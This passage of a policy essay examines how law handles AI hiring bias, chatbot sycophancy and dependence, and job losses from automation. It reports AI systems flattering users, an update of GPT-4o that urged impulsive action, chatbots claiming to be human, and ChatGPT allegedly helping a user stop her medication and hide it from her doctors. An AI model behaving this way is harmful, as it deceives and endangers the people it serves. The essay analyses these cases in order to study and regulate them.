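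Few people have sued employers over AI hiring tools. Experts suggest many applicants do not know when an employer uses AI, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

### Who enforces it

An agency that can demand records could help with this problem, and in 2023 the American agencies seemed ready to. That April, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Justice Department's civil rights division jointly declared that existing law applies to automated systems as it does to other practices. The EEOC later supported Mobley in opposing Workday's motion to dismiss.

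Federal policy then reversed. The EEOC deleted the guidance on algorithms that it had cited in Mobley's support, and on April 23, 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported that the EEOC had told staff in a memo to close pending disparate-impact charges by the end of the month. According to the president's order, the doctrine presumes discrimination wherever groups fare differently and so pushes employers to balance their hiring by race. The business-necessity defence partly answers this objection, because an employer can keep a test that predicts performance, though proving this costs money. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs like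 Mobley can still sue.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further than existing law by imposing a duty of care on companies and requiring risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It never took effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops all three requirements, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026).

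From January 1, 2027, Colorado requires companies to tell people when they use software to influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit and similar matters, according to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to describe the software's part in it. The person can ask for corrections and for a human to reconsider. Companies must keep records for at least three years.

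The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* builds on ordinary discrimination law more directly than the act it replaced. Under the bill, courts divide fault between the developer and the company that used the software. A developer is liable only if its customer used the product as the developer intended or marketed it. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other, or defend itself by saying that a machine made the decision.

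Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review duties. The legislature expected enforcement to take 0.4 of a full-time employee and set aside $46,190 for the first year. Fines can reach $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

The EU's AI Act follows the approach that Colorado abandoned. It classes hiring and credit-scoring systems as high-risk and requires their providers to manage risks, check training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending law in force since July 27 postponed them to December 2, 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Until then, the EU relies on its older discrimination and data-protection law.

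Rules set in advance also need enforcers. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing a law that requires employers to publish independent bias audits of their hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law lets employers decide whether their software is covered, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law.

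### Bias that training hides

Developers train language models to refuse racist requests and avoid stereotypes. This improves what a model writes when somebody mentions race, but researchers have found that it can leave other biases in place.

Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, tested older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In their main experiments, they presented the same content in African American English and in standard American English and asked what the speaker was like, without telling the models anyone's race. The newer of these models gave mostly favourable descriptions when asked directly about Black people, but the associations with the dialect were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded from human subjects since the 1930s.

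The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the dialect's speakers and 62.1% of the others. In murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the dialect's speakers and 22.8% of the others. Training on human feedback had reduced the overt stereotypes but not the covert ones. Courts don't ask language models for verdicts based on one sentence of speech, so the rates are weak evidence about actual courts. The comparison between the dialects is more informative because the researchers kept the content of the speech the same.

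In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2025) adapted a psychological test that people also find hard to game. They gave a model names or group labels and a list of words to pair with them. In a second test, they asked it to choose between two people for a role. Eight models trained to avoid bias showed stereotypes across race, gender, religion and health, in tests covering 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical work and people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs.

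Karvonen and Marks (2025) later found bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had models screen résumés that differed only in signs of race and gender. With a simple prompt and a warning against discrimination, the models seemed fair. When the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as a company description and an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Any gap favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

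For open models, they also found the directions in the network's internal activity that correspond to race and gender and neutralised them, which usually brought the gap below 1%. No court could have designed this fix, but a court could reasonably ask why a vendor had not tried it.

American discrimination law protects white and male applicants too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held unanimously that members of a majority group do not face a higher burden of proof than other plaintiffs. A vendor whose fix for one bias creates the opposite bias may therefore still be breaking the law.

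Developers have replaced nearly all the models in these studies, so the numbers don't show the size or even the direction of bias in current products. The method is still useful. A vendor that asks its model about race and gets a polite answer has learned very little about how the model ranks applicants. An auditor has to run the tool on realistic files and count who gets through, which is the kind of counting the four-fifths rule already involves.

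### Two measures of fairness that conflict

Suppose a developer could remove every stereotype from a program, and an employer used it to predict which applicants would leave the job within a year. The employer rejects everyone the program flags. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and 50% of group A would leave within a year, compared with 20% of group B. In both groups, 80% of the people the program flags would leave (its precision), and it misses 20% of those who would.

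| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Would stay | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| False-positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| Pass the screen | 500 | 800 |

Among applicants who would have stayed in the job, those in group A are four times as likely to be rejected as those in group B. The screen also fails the four-fifths rule, because the ratio of the two groups' selection rates (50% ÷ 80%) is 0.63, which is below 0.8.

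This follows from the definitions. Write *p* for the share who would leave, PPV for precision, FNR for the miss rate and FPR for the false-positive rate. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, here 0.2/0.8, or one in four. Dividing the wrong flags by the share who would stay, 1 − *p*, gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

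The false-positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B. If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups but *p* differs, the false-positive rates must differ too, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or never catches anyone.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), after a dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. The program's maker replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both races, which could be true even if ProPublica was right.

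Better engineering can reduce the errors, but someone still has to decide which group should bear the rest. To bring group A's false-positive rate down to 5% while still catching 80% of its leavers, the program would need a precision of 94% in group A (400 correct flags out of 425). Without a more accurate program, the employer would have to set a more lenient cut-off for group A and hire more people who leave. If the groups are races or sexes, American law forbids the more lenient cut-off, because in 1991 Congress banned separate cut-offs and adjusted scores on employment tests. People in group A may also have left at the higher rate of 50% because managers gave them worse shifts.

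The vendor often chooses which kind of error matters more when it decides what its program should optimise, and the employer may never learn that a choice was made. A legislature should set the limits on that choice, as Congress did when it barred employers from using different test cut-offs for different races or sexes. Within those limits, a sector regulator is better placed than a vendor to decide which error matters more, because wrongly jailing someone is a different harm from wrongly refusing them an interview. The law can then require employers to publish their error rates for each group and defend them. These are decisions about which values a system should follow, the normative half of alignment, and courts have been settling parts of it case by case under discrimination law since *Griggs*.

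### Misalignment or weak enforcement?

Biased software fits the definition of misalignment well. Gabriel and Ghazavi count it as a social form of the problem. It is also a technical failure when an employer asks for fair rankings and gets the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. But calling the bias misalignment doesn't add to the employer's legal duty. Under disparate impact law, a rejected applicant has the same claim whether the employer wanted the result, didn't care or tried in good faith to avoid it.

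The claim that bias is an enforcement problem explains more of what has gone wrong so far. The plaintiffs could sue Workday under the agency theory without a new statute. But they lack proof of which program scored whom, and the federal agency that might have obtained it has stopped bringing such cases. Vendors also have less reason to look for covert bias when it is unlikely to be detected.

Enforcing existing law is not enough on its own, because enforcers need evidence that companies may have no duty to create. Colorado's requirements to give notices and keep records for three years would provide some of that evidence. Companies must follow these rules before any harm is shown, but the rules apply to any software that materially influences a decision the law covers, whether or not anyone would describe the software as having goals. Colorado's definition of the technology does not use the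 words "artificial intelligence", as The National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) notes.

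## How far do consumer protection and product liability reach dependence on AI?

When a biased program turns down an applicant, the applicant loses something the law protects. It is harder to say how anyone has wronged people who come to depend on an AI system, because they have usually got what they asked for.

Dependence on AI can take three forms. A person can rely on a chatbot emotionally, going to it for the comfort and advice that friends used to give. A worker can lose a skill, or never learn it, by leaving the task to AI. An institution can become unable to work without an AI system, for example if a hospital no longer employs anyone who can schedule operations by hand. Courts and legislators have dealt mostly with emotional reliance, because families have sued over deaths they blame on it.

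### How a chatbot learns to agree

Chatbots tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes from training, in which developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the score includes users' ratings, and users like agreement, the model learns to agree.

Suppose a man asks whether he was right to skip his sister's wedding after a quarrel. Expert graders give a frank reply 8 out of 10 for quality and a flattering reply 5, while users give the frank reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total score, the frank reply scores higher, at 7.2 to 5.8. If they make up half, the flattering reply does, at 7 to 6. The flattering reply scores higher whenever user ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total, and a developer can give them that much weight without wanting flattery.

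OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing it on a Friday and began restoring the old version the following Monday. OpenAI's early diagnosis, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which combined with other changes to weaken the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

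OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. It did well in standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. It has since promised to add such tests and to hold back models over problems of this kind.

Other companies' models flatter people too. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and the forum judged that they had. The models sided with the writer in 51% of them. Selecting posts this way set the human rate at zero, so no model could score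 lower, but 51% is still high.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read one reply, which either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version, in points on a seven-point scale.

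| Experiment | Participants | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the quarrel | Would use the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined quarrel, adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
| Real quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

Participants trusted an adviser less when they thought it was an AI, but its flattery swayed them just as much. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read flattery.

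The experiments had no neutral adviser, because participants tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more contrite. The evidence for "dependence" in the title is that people said after one session that they would come back, which is much less serious than withdrawing from one's friends.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers randomly assigned only the type of chatbot and conversation. Participants chose how much to chat, so lonely people may simply have chatted more.

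### Wanted and unwanted dependence

OpenAI's written guidelines for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. The model's sycophancy was a failure of direct alignment, because its operator had told it not to behave that way. A company that earns more the longer people chat might instead train its chatbot to keep them talking. If that works, the system does what its operator wants and the user is harmed. Better techniques for making systems obey their operators would then make the product more habit-forming.

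A company can move from one situation to the other through what it learns. For example, it may discover that flattery brings people back, as Cheng and colleagues found, and choose to leave the flattery in. What its staff knew, and when, can then matter a great deal in court, particularly for punitive damages.

Product liability can cover both situations. Someone suing over a defective design has to show that the design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that the company wanted the harm. Product liability is therefore more useful here than the rules on intentional discrimination were for Derek Mobley, whose allegation that Workday knew of its software's effects was not enough under those rules.

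### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's case was the first big test of whether product liability applies to a chatbot. According to the complaint, as reported in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, her son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023, and his mental health declined sharply. He fell in love with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character and died by suicide in 2024. That October, Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and rehired both founders.

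Garcia argued that the company was strictly liable for the app because it was a defectively designed consumer product. She pointed to missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and characters that insisted they were real people or presented themselves as therapists. She also argued that the company had failed to warn parents. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI replied that strict product liability did not apply because its chatbot was software rather than a tangible good. The company also claimed that users had a free-speech right under the First Amendment to receive the chatbot's words.

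Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead on May 21, 2025. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She declined, at that stage, to hold that a language model's output is speech. Google stayed in the case as an alleged component maker because Garcia claimed that it had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. The judge dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, finding that the company's conduct was not outrageous enough.

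The legal scholar Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the distinction between an app's defects and its ideas nonsensical. He argues that design is a form of expression and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. He adds that the lack of an age check cannot be a defect, because the Constitution bars the government from requiring one online. That last argument has since weakened, because in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites verify their visitors' ages (*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*).

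His point about the line itself is harder to answer for sycophancy. A missing age check is plainly part of the design, but a flattering reply is only words, and the design choice behind it (how much weight to give users' ratings) is hidden in the training. A plaintiff would have to argue that the weighting was the defect and the reply only its result. That seems a fair description of the April update, but Conway's ruling does not settle whether a court would accept that argument.

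It never had to, because the parties settled. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing on January 7, 2026 disclosed an agreement covering Character.AI, its founders and Google, and that the defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case. The terms are secret, and the companies admitted no liability.

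No jury therefore decided whether the design was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. Conway had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and no other court has to follow the ruling. No appeals court reviewed it either. Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, as the free-speech group FIRE points out in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The lawsuits may still have changed the product. In November 2025, two months before the settlement, Character.AI banned minors from open-ended chats.

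### Harms that are hard to sue over

Cheong, Caliskan and Kohno (2024), in *Safeguarding human values*, had predicted trouble for cases like this one. They held a workshop with ten experts in law and computing, wrote five scenarios about future AI and worked out which American laws would help the people harmed. They concluded that the law works poorly when a company meant no harm or when nobody suffers a tangible injury. In one scenario, an AI tutor spreads hostility to gay people without defaming anyone in particular. In another, only rich school districts can afford the best AI teaching.

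Cheong and colleagues' fourth scenario closely resembles Garcia's case, though a journal had accepted their paper eight months before she sued. Riley becomes obsessed with a chatbot that imitates a former partner, withdraws from other people and ends up in hospital after self-harm. Cheong and colleagues thought that product liability or a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress might help Riley. In Garcia's case, the product liability claim survived the motion to dismiss, but the emotional distress claim did not. They also warned that Riley would have to rule out other causes of the injury. Garcia's case settled before a jury could consider that question.

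Most of the later suits involve deaths or physical injuries, which product liability has always covered, but causation is difficult to prove. The parents of Bowen Wan, a software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI on October 27, 2026. According to Khaama Press' *Parents Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Epilepsy Medication Advice*, they allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop her medicine in about 25 days and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. The medical examiner attributed her death to a known complication of epilepsy, so her parents will have to show that stopping the medicine contributed to her death. OpenAI has replied that the case involves an older version of ChatGPT.

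Courts can also hear claims on behalf of victims who never used the product. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that both estates are suing OpenAI, and that in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's in state court.

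Cheong and colleagues wrote that product liability deals only with physical injury, but a recent verdict casts some doubt on that. In March 2026 a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had suffered anxiety, a distorted view of her body and suicidal thoughts after using Instagram and YouTube as a child. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* describes features her lawyers compared to casino tricks, such as autoplaying videos and an endless feed. The judge upheld the verdict in June, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design harmed her regardless of the content she saw. Meta expects to win on appeal, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*.

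That case supports the main reply to the gap argument, that the law has dealt with habit-forming products before. Cheong and colleagues mainly tested what an injured person can win in court, but a government can sue without an injured plaintiff. The psychiatrist Joe Pierre notes in an interview with Frances (2026), *The Psychiatrist’s Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, that Kentucky sued Character.AI's maker in early 2026 for unfair and deceptive practices towards minors. American states used similar powers against the tobacco companies, which agreed in 1998 to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years.

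The history of tobacco regulation counts against the view that existing law is enough. The states' settlement with tobacco companies came 34 years after the Surgeon General's report on smoking and cancer, and in 2009 Congress still decided that cigarettes needed a statute and a regulator. The states were also claiming measurable medical costs. The Federal Trade Commission can act against small harms that affect many people, but under its 1980 policy on unfair practices, emotional harm is not ordinarily enough.

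So the gap exists, but it is narrower than Cheong and colleagues suggested. If a chatbot leaves millions of people half a point less willing to make up after a quarrel, none of them has a claim worth bringing, and a regulator would struggle to call it an injury. Cheng and colleagues describe sycophancy as "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm" and suggest that regulators require audits of a model's behaviour before release. Audits would suit such a diffuse effect better than lawsuits, because an auditor needs only a set of test questions and doesn't have to find a victim.

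The EU has closed part of the gap by amending ordinary law. Under a directive that member states must apply from December 9, 2026, product liability covers software, and people can claim for medically recognised harm to their psychological health. If Garcia's case had arisen there under the new rules, Character.AI could not have argued that software is not a product. People still could not claim for excessive attachment to a chatbot alone.

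### Laws on companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. If a reasonable person might think the chatbot was human, the operator must make clear that it is not. The operator must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis line. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

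New York has had a similar law since November 2025, but only its attorney general can enforce it. These laws reduce one difficulty in Garcia's case. A parent who can show that a company had no procedure for suicidal users does not have to persuade a court that the lack of one was a design defect. She must still connect that lack to the injury.

The reminders look weaker. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, telling people that their adviser was an AI did not reduce the effect of its flattery. A reminder to take a break may work better, but the experiment did not test one. An earlier version of SB 243 would also have targeted features that reward users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do. The legislature removed that provision, the one aimed most directly at dependence that a company wants.

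In October 2025 California also came close to regulating sycophancy itself. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain conduct, including putting validation of a child's beliefs ahead of the facts or the child's safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, fearing that it would amount to a ban on minors using chatbots. Because that provision covered what a system prioritizes, it would have been special treatment, unlike a requirement to refer users to a crisis line. Developers would also have found it hard to comply with. OpenAI, for example, did not want GPT-4o to flatter people, but it released a version that did because its tests missed the problem.

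### Lost skills and institutions that cannot switch off

Neither product liability nor companion-chatbot law does much for people who lose a skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A second version of the chatbot, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127% and caused almost no loss on the exam.

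Experienced professionals may lose skills as well. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to spot precancerous growths. When doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

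None of this gives a student or a doctor much of a case. The chatbot solved the problems it was given, and no court is likely to treat a poor exam result as a product injury. A patient can sue if a doctor misses a growth, but the court will ask whether the doctor met the professional standard, whatever caused the lapse.

A sector regulator can do more, because it can set requirements for the people who use the technology. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration, concerned that pilots relied too much on autopilots, urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A medical board could likewise require doctors to do some examinations without AI. Someone has to decide which skills are worth preserving this way, since some, such as long division, are rarely missed. If the AI finds more growths and is always available, patients lose little when doctors get worse at finding them without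 it.

An AI service that people depend on won't always be available. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and forcing hospitals to postpone operations. The customers had come to depend on one supplier, and the failure involved neither AI nor anything wrong with anyone's goals.

Financial regulators can already address this dependence through the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which since January 2025 has required banks and insurers to test their critical systems and plan how they would leave any technology supplier that supports an important function. The duty is the same whether the supplier provides a database or an AI agent. Few schools or law firms have to make such a plan, and if their supplier fails, the contract will often limit compensation to part of the fees they paid.

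## Can AI that does what it is told still widen inequality?

A family that sues over a chatbot can argue that the product was defective, but an office worker whose employer replaces her with software can't make that argument if the software works as intended. Courts don't compensate people for losing a job to a cheaper method.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, developed the distinction between direct and social alignment. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network and finds that it also makes them more politically polarised. His reaction determines which kind of alignment has failed, though the software and the harm are the same either way. If he is dismayed, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't mind and keeps using it, the system is doing what he wants and the failure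 is social.

The remedy depends on what Mark wants. If he is dismayed, he needs better engineering to help him work out his goal, convey it to the system and get the system to carry it out. If he is indifferent, he has no reason to use that help. He is imposing what economists call an externality, a cost that falls on people who neither agreed to it nor got anything in return. Somebody else has to make him take it into account, through social pressure, law or taxes.

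Markets reward direct alignment because buyers want systems that follow instructions. This incentive is imperfect, since a buyer who sees only the finished work may not notice that the system ignored a limit. Neither the buyer nor the seller has the same interest in protecting people outside the transaction. Customers and employees sometimes shame a company into behaving better, but Korinek and Balwit think such pressure is too weak by itself, and they warn that social alignment may be "an afterthought" for a system's creators.

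### Forty jobs

Suppose a firm pays 40 workers $50,000 a year each, $2 million in total, and replaces them with an AI system that does the same work for $1 million a year. The owners gain $1 million a year. The workers lose up to $2 million a year, depending on what they earn next.

| Average new pay per worker | Workers lose | Owners gain | Change in total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $0 | $1 million | +$1 million |
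| $35,000 | $600,000 | $1 million | +$400,000 |
| $25,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| $0 | $2 million | $1 million | −$1 million |

In these sums, the system's price covers real costs, such as electricity and engineers' time, and the workers' free time is given no value. In every row, the system has done exactly what the firm asked.

If the workers find new jobs at $35,000, the country as a whole is richer, but the workers are poorer. A 60% tax on the owners' gain would cover the workers' entire loss and still leave the owners $400,000 ahead. If the workers find no new jobs, their loss is twice the owners' gain, so no tax on that gain can cover it.

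The forty will also compete with other people for jobs, which pushes wages down. Korinek and Balwit class this as a pecuniary externality, an effect that works through prices. Economists don't usually count such effects as waste, since a lower wage for the worker is a lower cost for the employer. The objection to them is about who ends up with the money. Korinek and Balwit therefore suggest that if a society wants an equitable distribution of income, it could tax excessive automation, rather than ban automation, and pay the proceeds to the people who lost their jobs.

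Better direct alignment can hurt the workers. While the system is unreliable, the firm might keep ten of the forty to check its output. It then spends $1.5 million and saves $500,000. Once engineers make the system reliable, the firm can dismiss the checkers too and save the full $1 million.

### Jobs and pay since ChatGPT

Economists disagree about whether this is happening on any scale. For the August 2026 update of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the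 two most exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81).

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and by 4% even in the most exposed group, so the payroll data show no general loss of jobs. Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it. Base pay hardly diverged, although the figures leave out bonuses and shares.

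Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. By another of their measures, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth, but that gap halves when they account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. In a national census survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap was 2.2 points, compared with 13.2 in the payroll data.

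Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for juniors' falling share of new hires. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home (the two rankings correlate at 0.77), and juniors are harder to supervise and train from a distance. Modelled separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in juniors' share of new hires by 2025. In a model that included both, the remote-work effect remained, while the AI effect shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

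Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford also accounted for remote work in their payroll data, but this narrowed the gap only from 18 points to 15. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used data from online professional profiles and job advertisements.

The timing of the fall in junior hiring doesn't settle its cause either. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (OPB, 2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the fall began about six months before ChatGPT came out, which leads him to suspect remote work. But occupations exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic, and some of the early fall may have been the end of that boom. The Stanford team estimates that exposed jobs were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 and then kept losing ground for more than three years.

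*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked at unemployment instead, using the US government's monthly household survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in the summer of 2026, nor did it rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but did not change the result. This is compatible with the Stanford finding, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a restaurant is counted as employed, but not in the occupation exposed to AI.

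European figures are just as mixed. In France, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed, without a wave of layoffs, according to Bertheau's *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes* (2026). In Germany, the ifo Institute found a 14% fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed jobs. But the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young across all 27 member states, according to Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Between 2022 and 2025, the hiring rate fell from 17.9% to 15.9% for young people and from 10.2% to 8.9% for those aged 30 to 49, a proportionally slightly larger fall for the older group.

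Lambert and Schindler describe two studies of pay. In one, starting wages for junior jobs fell 6.3% at firms exposed to AI. The other, based on official Danish records, found little effect on earnings two years after ChatGPT's release. According to Temple University (2026), the economist Joshua Mask found lower pay for new workers in jobs suited to remote work, but no consistent pay penalty in jobs exposed to AI.

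Young people in several countries seem to be finding it harder to get into jobs exposed to AI, but how much of this is due to AI is unknown. None of these studies measures the gap between owners and workers, which is the gap that grows in the example. If wages lagged behind what workers produced, profits could rise at the workers' expense with little change in employment.

### Matching the tool to the cause

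Taxing automation would help young people less than a government hoped if remote work were the main thing keeping them out of jobs. Lambert and Schindler expect better management of remote staff to solve much of the problem they describe, but say that more dramatic remedies would be needed if AI were the main cause. Subsidised apprenticeships would make juniors cheaper to hire in either case, so a government could introduce them before economists agree on the cause.

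An automation tax is also hard to apply accurately. Officials can count the forty people a firm dismisses, but they can't tell how many it would have hired without the software. A general tax on profits avoids this problem because nobody has to establish which program replaced whom, and the revenue can pay for wage top-ups or retraining. Governments could also stop taxing labour in ways that favour automation. American employers pay a 7.65% payroll tax on wages like these, which adds $153,000 to the firm's $2 million wage bill. The firm would therefore save money by switching even if the system cost $2.1 million, which is more than it pays the workers. Cutting that tax and raising the money elsewhere would discourage such wasteful automation without requiring a law specific to AI.

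Labour law mostly protects people who already have jobs. The US law on mass layoffs requires 60 days' notice, but generally only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs, so forty workers laid off together would generally get no notice under it. In the EU, their employer would normally have to consult their representatives first. Neither rule helps a graduate whom no one hires, and if dismissing people becomes expensive enough, employers may hire even fewer. Collective bargaining can win workers more than notice or consultation. In 2023, after a 148-day strike, Hollywood's writers won a contract that stops studios from requiring them to use AI.

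Competition policy affects who gets the savings. If the firm has rivals with the same system, they will cut prices and customers will get much of the $1 million saved. If only one company sells such systems, it can charge $1.9 million instead of $1 million, and the firm will still buy. The seller then takes $900,000 of the savings and the firm's owners keep $100,000. The workers lose the same amount in each case, so breaking up the seller would not replace a tax or a transfer.

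### Could an aligned system do this instead?

A developer who tried to build concern for the workers into the system would have to choose a way of adding up people's interests, and Korinek and Balwit explain why no neutral one is available. A system that maximised total income would approve the replacement if the workers found new jobs at $35,000, but one that put the worst-off first would reject it if the forty were the poorest people affected and nobody compensated them. Korinek and Balwit argue that a system should follow only those social preferences on which people broadly agree, such as saving lives. That would not settle when a firm may automate a job, because people do not broadly agree about it.

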